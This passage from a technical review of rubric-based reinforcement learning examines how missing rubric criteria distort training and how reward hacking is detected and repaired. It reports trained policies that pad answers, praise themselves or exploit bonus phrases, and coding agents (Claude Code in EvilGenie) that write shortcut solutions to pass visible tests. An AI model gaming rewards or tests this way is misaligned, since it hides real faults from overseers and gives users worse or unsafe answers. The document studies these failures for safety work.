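Developers can also use planted omissions to test a reviewer, by removing criteria from good rubrics and counting how often the reviewer identifies what is missing. A reviewer that rarely does so is not useful, but even one that usually does may be worse at finding real omissions, because a rubric writer had already thought of every criterion that was removed.

### Human audits

Human reviewers may have knowledge that a model lacks. For *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) had human annotators prepare and verify 300 tasks for AI agents, with 2,159 rubric items, and also ran a human study of whether the rubrics were adequate.

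Their benchmark also illustrates a gap that is easy to miss when reading a rubric. An agent may complete its task by doing something forbidden, so Ye and colleagues record the agent's actions, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the files it left behind. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full grading system detected. A rubric that covers only the finished work leaves out how the agent produced it, and an auditor who sees only the finished work has little reason to object.

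Of the 300 tasks, 86 have explicit lists of forbidden actions. An auditor checking coverage would have to decide whether each of the other 214 has no dangerous shortcut or has one that nobody thought of.

Experts can also help test a rubric by writing answers for it to score. If a physician's answer scores badly, the rubric may require things that a good physician leaves out, or fail to credit what makes the answer good. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its own physician-written rubrics. They didn't establish why, and some of those answers may be poor. They also excluded the chemistry tasks of another expert benchmark after finding vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. They still recommend that experts always review the rubrics their method generates.

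### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

Most of these checks rely on a second look, and its value depends on whether the second reviewer misses the same things as the first. Suppose the rubric writer and the reviewer each overlook a proportion p of what matters, and let c be the correlation between their oversights. The share that both miss is

p² + c · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, that is 4% if their oversights are independent, 12% if c is 0.5, and 20% if they overlook exactly the same things, in which case the review finds nothing.

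In *Rubric Armor*, one model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects and repairs it. The quality judge doesn't see the rubric, but it has the same knowledge as the attacker. If the model treats a wrong dosage as correct, it won't propose the error as a defect, and it wouldn't confirm the defect if one were proposed. Only the judge that scores answers against the rubric is a different model. When Yang and colleagues tried other models, they replaced the model in all the other roles at once, so their experiments don't show whether an outside reviewer would have caught more defects.

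The same model did find defects that its first rubric had let through, so its blind spot isn't total. An attack can help a model remember to ask about dosages, but if the model doesn't know that a dosage is false, the reviewer needs knowledge from a different family of models or from a pharmacist. The five models that inspected HealthBench Professional agreed only weakly, which could be noise or could mean that they have different blind spots, in which case several reviewers are better than one.

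Changing the reviewer doesn't help catch behavior that first appears during training. The edits start from the untrained model's answers, and the attacks are what a model writes when asked to cheat. A policy in training may learn a behavior that appears in neither, such as ending every answer with praise for the assistant. Sampling many answers from the untrained model and reading the highest-scoring ones gives some warning, but only about behavior the model already shows occasionally. Some researchers therefore keep revising the rubric while the policy trains.

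A precaution that takes less work is to include basic criteria in the rubric even if every current answer passes them. This goes against the usual advice on writing rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues advise against basic criteria that any existing model would pass, and their search through the rejected drafts skips criteria that every sample answer meets. That makes sense for ranking models, because such criteria don't distinguish between them. In training, however, they can guard against new errors. A criterion such as "any dosage is correct" has no effect on training while every answer in a group passes it, but starts to affect training as soon as an answer gets a dosage wrong. The drawbacks are minor, mainly the judge's time and an occasional mistaken verdict.

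## Detecting distortion during and after training

Some faults appear only after the policy has begun to change, so developers have to keep checking during training. A measurement other than the training score helps only if it can detect the fault, and some of the most common measurements can't detect omissions from the rubric.

### What each signal can detect

One common check is to have a stronger judge apply the same rubric. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, for example, Yang and colleagues graded the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If g₁ is the training judge's verdict on the first criterion and h₁ is the stronger judge's, their scores differ by

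[w₁(g₁ − h₁) + w₂(g₂ − h₂) + … + wₖ(gₖ − hₖ)] / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each term belongs to a criterion listed in the rubric, so a missing criterion can't affect the result. With the original fever rubric, both judges give the answer with the false dosage a score of 1.0, so the difference is zero. The comparison, which Scale AI used to calculate its exploitation rate, therefore detects judging errors but not omissions from the rubric.

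Detecting an omission in the training rubric requires a standard other than that rubric, such as held-out criteria, rubric-free judging or human review.

| Signal | Fault it can detect | Blind spot | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, same rubric | Judging errors | Anything the rubric omits | Calls to a stronger model |
| Self-internalization gap | Progress on the rubric has stopped | Anything the rubric omits | Sampling from the policy |
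| Agent that reads training logs | A visible habit that spreads | Errors that look like good answers | A few cents per run in one study |
| Held-out criteria | Omissions that the held-out list covers | Anything both lists omit | Experts' time to write the list |
| Rubric-free judging | Faults that change the overall impression | The judge's own tastes, and rare faults | Judging each pair in both orders |
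| Human review | Faults that the reviewer recognizes | Rare faults, and gaps in the reviewer's knowledge | Minutes of expert time per answer |

A fall in one of the last three measures shows that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. If the stronger judge's score on the training rubric has leveled off while the training judge's score keeps rising, judging errors are at least partly responsible. If both scores are rising, the next step is to check individual criteria. A decline on listed criteria, like the one in conciseness in the chat experiments, suggests a problem with how the criteria are combined. If the listed criteria have not declined but the independent measure still falls, the rubric most likely omits a relevant criterion. All three faults can also occur together.

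Held-out criteria reveal an omission in the training rubric only if they cover things the rubric doesn't. Of the two held-out lists in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, only the physicians' consensus criteria showed the decline. If the old and new criteria both mostly reward mentioning relevant items, scores on both will tend to rise together.

Held-out criteria also lose some of their independence when developers act on them. A developer who picks the best of 20 checkpoints by a held-out score also selects for errors in that score. The final evaluation therefore needs separate criteria that developers haven't used to make any decisions.

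### The self-internalization gap

Grading every checkpoint with several leading models is expensive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how much the policy's answers still depend on whether it is given the rubric. The calculation has four steps.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
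2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

In symbols,

Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose an answer about the baby's fever averages −1.0 per token with the rubric in view and −1.5 without it. Its contribution to Δ is −0.5, which means that a typical token is e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times likelier when the policy can read the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, Δ rises towards zero. (Δ is an estimate of a KL divergence with its sign reversed. A true KL divergence can't be negative, but averaging per token weakens that guarantee when answers differ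 in length.)

The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. The policy's ordinary answers always scored at least 0.45 lower. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, so training was mostly teaching the policy to write answers like these without seeing the rubric.

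In all four main runs, Δ correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). The timing of their peaks is better evidence, because rising curves tend to correlate anyway. Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other in every run. With the weak judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then leveled off or fell, while the training score peaked at or near the last checkpoint.

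Developers can use Δ for early stopping by saving checkpoints, training until Δ has clearly passed its peak, and going back to the checkpoint where Δ was highest. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical policies of three sizes.

| Policy size | Peak of the panel's score | Peak of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | Step 200 | Step 200 |
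| 32 billion parameters | Step 400 | Step 325 |

Stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the panel's best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training score. The method works, but the benefit was small here because the panel's score had mostly leveled off rather than collapsed.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that longer answers do not explain why the gap closes. Longer answers could narrow it because they contain more formulaic text, which is easy to predict, but answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong judge.

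### Why the gap misses omissions

In the first step, the policy writes answers to meet the listed criteria. Everything else about the answers depends on the policy's habits, which affect both log-probabilities in the subtraction. Suppose the policy states a false dosage with probability 5% early in training and 20% later, whether or not it can read the rubric. The log-probabilities with and without the rubric are equal both times, so the dosage token always contributes zero to Δ.

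A habit affects Δ only if it differs between the two settings. Training never shows the policy the rubric, so the policy might become careless only when the rubric is absent. The instructions for the first step also ask the policy to remain truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood. Δ could therefore respond to some omissions by accident, but it isn't a reliable way to detect them.

The problem also appeared in the runs with the strong judge. Δ rose until the end of training in both subjects, so a developer using it would have chosen a checkpoint at or near the end. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on medical prompts. In science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons on overall quality.

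The correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 don't contradict this, because they compare Δ with the panel's score on the same rubric. The check on the answers from the first step also used that rubric, so it couldn't show whether those answers had become less accurate in ways the rubric ignores. If those answers were sampled from a frozen copy of the starting model, the qualities the rubric doesn't list would stay fixed. Δ would then fall if the policy drifted away from those qualities, but harmless changes in style would also lower it.

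### Biases with a known starting point

To test a detector, researchers need to know when the fault began. The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called CHERRL, makes this possible by adding a known bias to the reward:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

One judge computes the rubric score, and a second judge sets a bonus, b, to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers train the policy on the sum and record the two parts separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four features on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following collection VerInstruct, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

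The researchers define hacking as beginning when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both reach set thresholds. The threshold for the average bonus is between 0.08 and 0.12. Each bonus is 0.5, so 16% to 24% of answers must earn it. The threshold for the share of top-scoring answers is between 15% and 30%. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common starting step as the onset. The table shows the range from the earliest starting step to the latest.

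| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | The phrase "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct | The word "empower" | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
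| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of finding the feature in answers with a rubric score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in the rest. For example, if self-praise appears in 10% of the good answers and 18% of the others, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.18/0.82), or about 0.5.

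Within each dataset, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset. The researchers suggest that ordinary training on the rubric makes a feature that accompanies success more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. This fits the covariance rule for omitted attributes, under which training increases whatever tends to occur in high-scoring answers. However, with only three runs per dataset, chance alone would produce this order in both datasets one time in 36. The highest ratio was only 1.09, so no feature was strongly tied to success. The better-supported finding is that self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took hold much later.

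After onset, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. A developer who checks every 100 steps could therefore see a feature go from rare at one check to dominant at the next.

### An agent that reads training logs

The last column of the table comes from an automated detector, a language model (Qwen3.5-plus) with tools for reading and analyzing training logs. It could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In its successful searches, it compared early and late answers, guessed at a suspicious habit, measured how often that habit occurred at different steps, and narrowed down when the habit began to spread.

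Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, though the estimate for that run was still within the range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same language model and 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

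The agent was better at finding when the hacking began than at identifying the hack. In the run that rewarded the phrase "feel free", it reported that answers were getting longer, although it cited the phrase as evidence. The reported comparison includes only the six runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and an agent that flagged every log could do well.

CHERRL tests biases that someone adds to the reward, not criteria that are missing from it. It measures answer quality by the rubric score without the added bias. If the HealthBench rubrics omit something important, a policy that gets worse in that respect still counts as sound.

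Distortion from missing criteria may also be harder to detect in the logs. A phrase like "feel free" is easy to count, but a reader who doesn't know the drug can't tell a false dosage from a correct one. The agent might still notice padding, because it compares early answers with late ones and isn't limited to the rubric's criteria. For a comparable test of omissions, researchers could remove one criterion from a good rubric, train on the rest, and keep scoring the removed criterion separately. The step at which that score began to fall would be the known onset of the distortion.

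### Tastes of rubric-free judges

Judging without a rubric can reveal something the rubric omits, but it also introduces the judge's own preferences. The best-known numbers in its favor come from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing lawyers assessed answers to 30 commercial legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality, using prompts that set six traits, such as precision and completeness, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair.

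The order of the levels based on pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, compared with 4.73 minutes for scoring one answer.

These correlations make the difference between single judgments look larger than it is. A lawyer comparing two answers chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores put it first 54.2% of the time. The correlations are based on pooled judgments for each task, which magnifies a small advantage. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. The majority of 17 independent judgments is right 93% of the time if each judgment has a 66.9% chance of being right, and 64% of the time if each has a 54.2% chance.

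Length explains much of the lawyers' advantage. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in a pair was longer. Lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance is associated with length. If that share applied to the whole dataset, removing it would lower the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. This correction is unfair because a thorough legal answer may need to be long and rubric scores may depend on length too. But the study doesn't show that lawyers recognize deeper qualities that rubrics miss.

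The design also favors overall impressions. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, notes that the prompts moved all the traits up or down together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference rubrics are meant to capture. It also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. *SoK* reports that on American law exams, a judge that used a rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. Judges can therefore compare answers and still use explicit criteria.

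A judge that favors length will tend to miss the padding that rubric training often produces. The Scale AI panel had the opposite bias because it was instructed to favor short, accurate answers. Its evaluation was "rubric-free" only in the sense that it didn't use the training rubric, since the instructions amounted to a short general rubric. Judges can also disagree completely, as they did on the science policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

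CHERRL reports a case in which a general benchmark missed a decline in instruction following. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. The researchers suspect that the judge shared the preferences the policy had learned to exploit. Arena-Hard's prompts may also have given the policy fewer opportunities to fail.

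Several precautions reduce these problems. Mahmoud and colleagues had each pair of answers judged in both orders, which cancels a preference for the first answer. Developers can repeat the length reversal from *JudgmentBench* on a sample of their own pairs. They can also ask for a separate rating of factual correctness, so that they don't mistake a dislike of long answers for a loss of accuracy.

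Language models are also only a rough substitute for experts. When GPT-5.4 compared the legal answers in pairs, its ranking of the levels had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking.

### Held-out tests with the same gap

Computer code seems easier to check independently, because developers can keep some tests hidden. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming contest problems. The agents could read and run most of the tests for each problem, but a random 30%, up to ten, stayed hidden. The study involved no training, but the agents had a visible score to satisfy, and the hidden tests served as held-out criteria.

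On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code wrote six faulty solutions that used shortcuts to pass every visible test. A typical shortcut is to solve small inputs properly and return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. Three of the six failed the hidden tests. The other three passed those too, because the benchmark's tests didn't cover the cases where their shortcuts fail.

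Because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, they can show whether a program depends on the particular tests it could read, but they can't reveal cases missing from the whole collection. For example, if none of the 30 tests for a problem has a large input with a nonzero answer, no way of dividing them will expose the shortcut.

Rubrics carry the same risk. A developer might set aside a third of the criteria in a medical rubric and train on the rest. If the rubric has no criterion about dosages, a policy that gives wrong dosages can score well on both parts. The held-out criteria need to come from a different author or source, such as patient complaint records.

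Having GPT-5 read the problems and programs, without seeing any tests, worked better on the code. On the unambiguous problems, it raised one false alarm, and Gabor and colleagues know of no faulty solution by Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that it missed. However, they closely reviewed only 27 problems, nearly all because an automatic check had flagged them, so they probably would not have counted a fault that every check missed. They also warn that contest programs are easier to judge than large software projects.

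### Rare faults

Overall comparisons can miss a serious but uncommon fault. In the earlier example, ideal training with β = 0.1 raised the share of fever answers with a correct dosage from 19% to 62%, and the share with a false one from 1% to 3.2%. Judges without a rubric would probably prefer the trained model, because training made many more answers helpful than dangerous. They might be right on balance, but the developer could not tell from the win rate that false dosages had roughly tripled.

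A pharmacist who reads 50 of the trained model's answers has an 80% chance of seeing at least one false dosage. That is enough to find the problem but not to show that training made it worse, since 50 answers from the untrained model would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the pharmacist would need roughly 660 answers from each model. Reading all of them at the pace of the lawyers' rubric scoring would take more than 100 hours.

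The pharmacist could save time by reading only the answers that mention a dosage, but would find that one dosage in 20 was false both before and after training. Reviewers therefore need to count errors per answer as well as per claim.

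## What happens when missing criteria are added

A trained policy can get worse for several reasons at once, and inspecting its answers rarely shows which ones are responsible. A more direct test is to add the missing criterion to the reward and train again. If its absence caused the distortion, the distortion should decrease.

### A score for every sentence

A coverage score resembles recall, the share of relevant material that a search finds. Recall is usually paired with precision, the share of the search results that are relevant. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds precision to the rubric reward with a four-step method called FORK.

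1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The judge marks which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion is worth one point of credit, divided equally among its units, so two sentences that make the same point get half each.
3. The judge sets a credit threshold for the answer. Units that reach it count as necessary.
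4. Separately, the judge decides whether each unit is factually correct.

Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. With R for the coverage score, the reward is an F-score:

reward = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

If β is 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two, and a larger β gives coverage more influence.

In the fever example, suppose answer A has one sentence on the cause and one on the warning signs. Answer B adds a sentence on rest and fluids and another with a false dosage. Answer C is the same as B but with the correct dosage. The threshold is 0.5 and β is 1.

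| Answer | Coverage | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no home care advice | 0.80 | 2/2 | 0.89 |
| B, false dosage | 1.00 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| C, correct dosage | 1.00 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| C with six irrelevant sentences | 1.00 | 4/10 | 0.57 |

By coverage alone, B beats A and ties with C. The F-score puts B below both, even though nobody wrote a criterion about dosages.

But FORK uses the rubric to determine which content is necessary. If C also warned that many cold remedies contain the same painkiller, and no criterion required this warning, coverage would stay at 1.00 but the F-score would fall to 0.89. FORK makes up for missing penalties on errors and padding, but it also penalizes useful content that the rubric omits.

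### FORK and simpler repairs

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts, separately with FORK and with several simpler repairs. GPT-5.4 then compared each policy's answers with the original model's, without using a rubric. All figures except length are percentages.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins on RubricHub | Wins on HealthBench | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
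| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 8,457 |
| Criteria added online | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 22.1 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 3,584 |
| F-score, necessity judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 63.4 | 4,312 |
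| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 3,533 |

Ryu and colleagues summarize the improvement as a rise from 10.6% to 68.0% on RubricHub and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The starting figures are for the policy trained with online criteria. The figures for the ordinary coverage score were even lower, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

In one example, a user asked about a cough, and the policy trained on coverage repeatedly finished its reply, signed off as Qwen, and started again with more detail. With β set to 1.25, FORK reached the same average coverage (35.8%) with answers less than half as long, so the extra length added almost no coverage.

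In the Scale AI study, factual correctness on a seven-point scale was 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training on coverage and 4.81 after training with FORK. FORK prevented most of the loss but did not improve accuracy beyond its starting level. Overall quality rose from 4.94 to 5.20.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The original instructions came from the Scale AI study and favor short, accurate answers. With different instructions, FORK's win rate on RubricHub rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the version that judged necessity directly nearly matched it, rising from 44.0% to 84.6%. Another version, with precision criteria written before training, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues did not repeat this check for the coverage rewards, so the instructions may also partly explain their very low win rates.

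In science, where coverage training had done less harm, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5% on RubricHub. On ResearchQA, it rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

### Why two extra criteria did so little

The two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, cover the same qualities as FORK. Adding them to the rubric raised the RubricHub win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%, whereas judging the same qualities sentence by sentence in an F-score raised it to 44.0%.

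Weight probably explains part of the difference. In a rubric with 30 other criteria, two criteria of average weight hold about 6% of the points. They also give no credit for partial progress. If four of an answer's 40 sentences are false, correcting one still leaves the answer failing the criterion, whereas with FORK the same correction can raise precision by 1/40. And if all 16 answers in a GRPO group contain an error, the general criterion has no effect on the update.

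General criteria can work better elsewhere. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one added criterion recovered more than a quarter of the lost appropriateness.

Increasing the weight of absence criteria helped little because RubricHub has few of them, and because a heavier penalty for one forbidden statement doesn't discourage other false statements that no criterion mentions.

The F-score itself explains less of FORK's success. Replacing it with a plain average of precision and coverage gave 55.3% precision and 26.2% coverage, compared with 53.2% and 32.5% for the F-score. Both rules gave more than twice the precision of training on coverage alone. The F-score mainly protects coverage. When β is 1, a small increase in coverage (R) raises the F-score by 2P²/(P + R)² times that increase, where P is precision. At P = 0.5 and R = 0.3, this factor is 0.78, while the corresponding factor for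 precision is 0.28. A plain average gives both a factor of 0.5, so the policy can more easily trade coverage for precision.

How the judge assesses necessity also matters. Ryu and colleagues deleted the sentences that FORK classed as unnecessary from 40 answers generated before training. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they instead asked the judge directly which sentences were unnecessary, coverage fell gradually from the start. This test favors FORK, which assigns credit according to the criteria that coverage measures, but the result is consistent with the difference in win rates.

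### Rubrics that change during training

The online criteria in the table come from OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) introduced to catch problems as they appear. At each training step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the starting model or the previous version of the policy. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the prompt's original rubric.

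In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, though one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant fact about the solubility of calcium carbonate. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that separates them.

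Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from missing criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria, then

size of the error in the training gradient ≤ G · (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G is the root mean square size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The limit holds because the missing criteria can't change any answer's reward by more than their total weight. Adding one of them lowers the limit. The result assumes, however, that the new criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight, which o3-mini can't guarantee.

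Rezaei and colleagues report that OnlineRubrics improves results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. In the medical experiments with FORK, it reached the highest coverage, but its policy met only 36.9% of the absence criteria, down from 40.4% before training. The new criteria seem to have mostly rewarded more content. The method also relies on differences between two models' responses, so if both give the same false dosage, the comparison won't prompt o3-mini to add a criterion about it.

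*CARE* compares the policy's answers with better reference answers, rather than with those of an earlier version of the policy. Before training, GPT-4.1 sees the rubric and writes a reference answer to each prompt, which two other models check. At each step, the judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with this reference. If the answer meets a criterion only through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. An answer that breaks any prohibition gets zero reward. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference in quality into a new or stricter criterion. The changes take effect when the prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later.

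Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. InfoBench measures instruction following.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Two general criteria added | 2.4 | 82.0 |
| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 |
| Repairs to tricks, without the veto | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Repairs to tricks, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Repairs to tricks, with both | 5.3 | 82.9 |
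| Quality differences only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Adding the prohibitions to the ordinary sum raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.4 points, and enforcing them with a veto raised it by another 1.9. The effect of adding a missing criterion therefore depends on how it is combined with the others.

The policy trained only on quality differences improved quickly and had the second-highest win rate against the reference answers through step 150. But its win rate peaked around step 200 and then fell. With the two general criteria, the decline began around step 220. Only full CARE kept improving for all 300 steps, ending at 47%.

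The reference answers made the judge much better at recognizing tricks. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions when it had a reference and 67.1% when it didn't. Imitating the references directly scored only 1.3 on Arena-Hard, so copying does not explain CARE's results. However, the references also bring in a stronger model's idea of quality, because GPT-4.1's preferences can enter through the new criteria. Li and colleagues warn that biases in the reference answers and the judge may spread this way.

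### Contrasts between excellent answers

CARE concentrates on the highest-scoring answer because of an argument by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, about where errors in a reward do the most harm. Let u be the proxy score, spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the starting model's answers, and let q(u) be the true quality of answers with that score. The ideal KL-penalized policy has an expected quality of

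∫₀¹ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β · (exp(1/β) − 1)]

The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores has 63% of the total and the bottom half has 0.7%. A reward can therefore misrank most poor answers and still train a good policy if it ranks the best answers correctly.

The formula assumes that all answers with the same score are equally good. A missing criterion breaks that assumption, since an answer with a false dosage and one with the correct dosage can both score 1.0. The practical advice still applies, because training reinforces tied answers most when they have the highest scores.

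Before training starts, Zhang and colleagues look for criteria that break such ties. They score answers from strong models with the current rubric, take the top two, and ask GPT-4.1 to identify what distinguishes them and revise the rubric to reflect it. They can then repeat the cycle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the "good" answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the "great" ones, with other leading models added for diversity. The win rates below are measured against Qwen3-8B, for policies trained from Qwen3-8B-Base.

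| Source of the new criteria | Wins, health | HealthBench score | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs, more diverse | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

By design, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench score is the more independent check. Revising the rubric with good answers (second row) lowered that score slightly, while revising it with great answers raised it. The improvement therefore depended on what the new criteria required, not on revision alone.

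Comparing excellent answers has the opposite weakness to reading a policy's worst answers. If every excellent answer gives the correct dosage, the comparison will not reveal that the rubric needs a criterion for dosage.

### The part of a preference score that a rubric misses

Another repair uses a preference model instead of new written criteria. Xia and colleagues assume that the model already captures qualities missing from the rubric, and they add only the part of its score that the rubric does not predict. Their method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), computes this residual with the whitening formula from their analysis of rubric dimensions, placing the preference score last.

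Suppose the rubric has one dimension, rubric scores have a correlation ρ of 0.6 with preference scores, and an answer is one standard deviation above its group on the rubric. If its preference score is 0.6, the value predicted from its rubric score, the residual is zero. If its preference score is −0.5, the residual is about −1.4, and the answer loses much of its advantage. A long-winded answer that satisfies the rubric could lose points this way even if the rubric has no criterion against padding.

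Xia and colleagues tested RSDC on chat with Qwen3-4B and a Skywork reward model. The late-training averages on Arena-Hard were 67.4 for the rubric alone, 77.1 for the preference model alone, 78.1 for the sum of the two, and 79.6 for RSDC. Most of RSDC's improvement over the rubric alone came from using a preference model at all. This is somewhat expected, because Arena-Hard compares whole answers, which is similar to how preference models are trained.

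The residual also contains the preference model's biases. If the rubric already measured every real quality in the preference score, only bias and noise would remain, and dividing by √(1 − ρ²) would magnify them, by a factor of 2.3 at ρ = 0.9. RSDC then gives the residual the same weight as each rubric dimension. The method is therefore safest when the rubric is very incomplete and can do harm when it is nearly complete. Fein and colleagues found that a Skywork model of the same size, also built on Llama, often favored answers that agreed with a user's mistake. Few rubrics would predict that preference, so it would pass into the residual.

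Xia and colleagues limited the test to chat because they had no ready-made preference models for science or medicine. A judge relying on a general impression is also least likely to catch a false claim in those subjects.

### Why random omissions can help

*Rubric Dropout* seems to contradict the idea that missing criteria cause distortion. At each training step, the method randomly removes a share of every rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and scores all the answers in a group on the remaining criteria. Yang and colleagues found that this improved Qwen3-8B's scores late in training, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on rubrics not used in training.

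| Share removed | HealthBench, hard subset | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| About 60% | 27.7 | – |

Dropout, which removed half the criteria, barely changed each run's best medical score but reduced the later decline. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout also lowered the share of criteria that only the weaker training judge passed, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

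The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with half the criteria removed, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 with no criteria removed. The science gains are larger. Xia and colleagues also found improvements on all four of their benchmarks, whether they removed 30% or 50% of the criteria.

The contradiction disappears when we average over many steps. If each criterion has a probability f of being absent, then

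average difference in points = (1 − f) · difference on the full rubric

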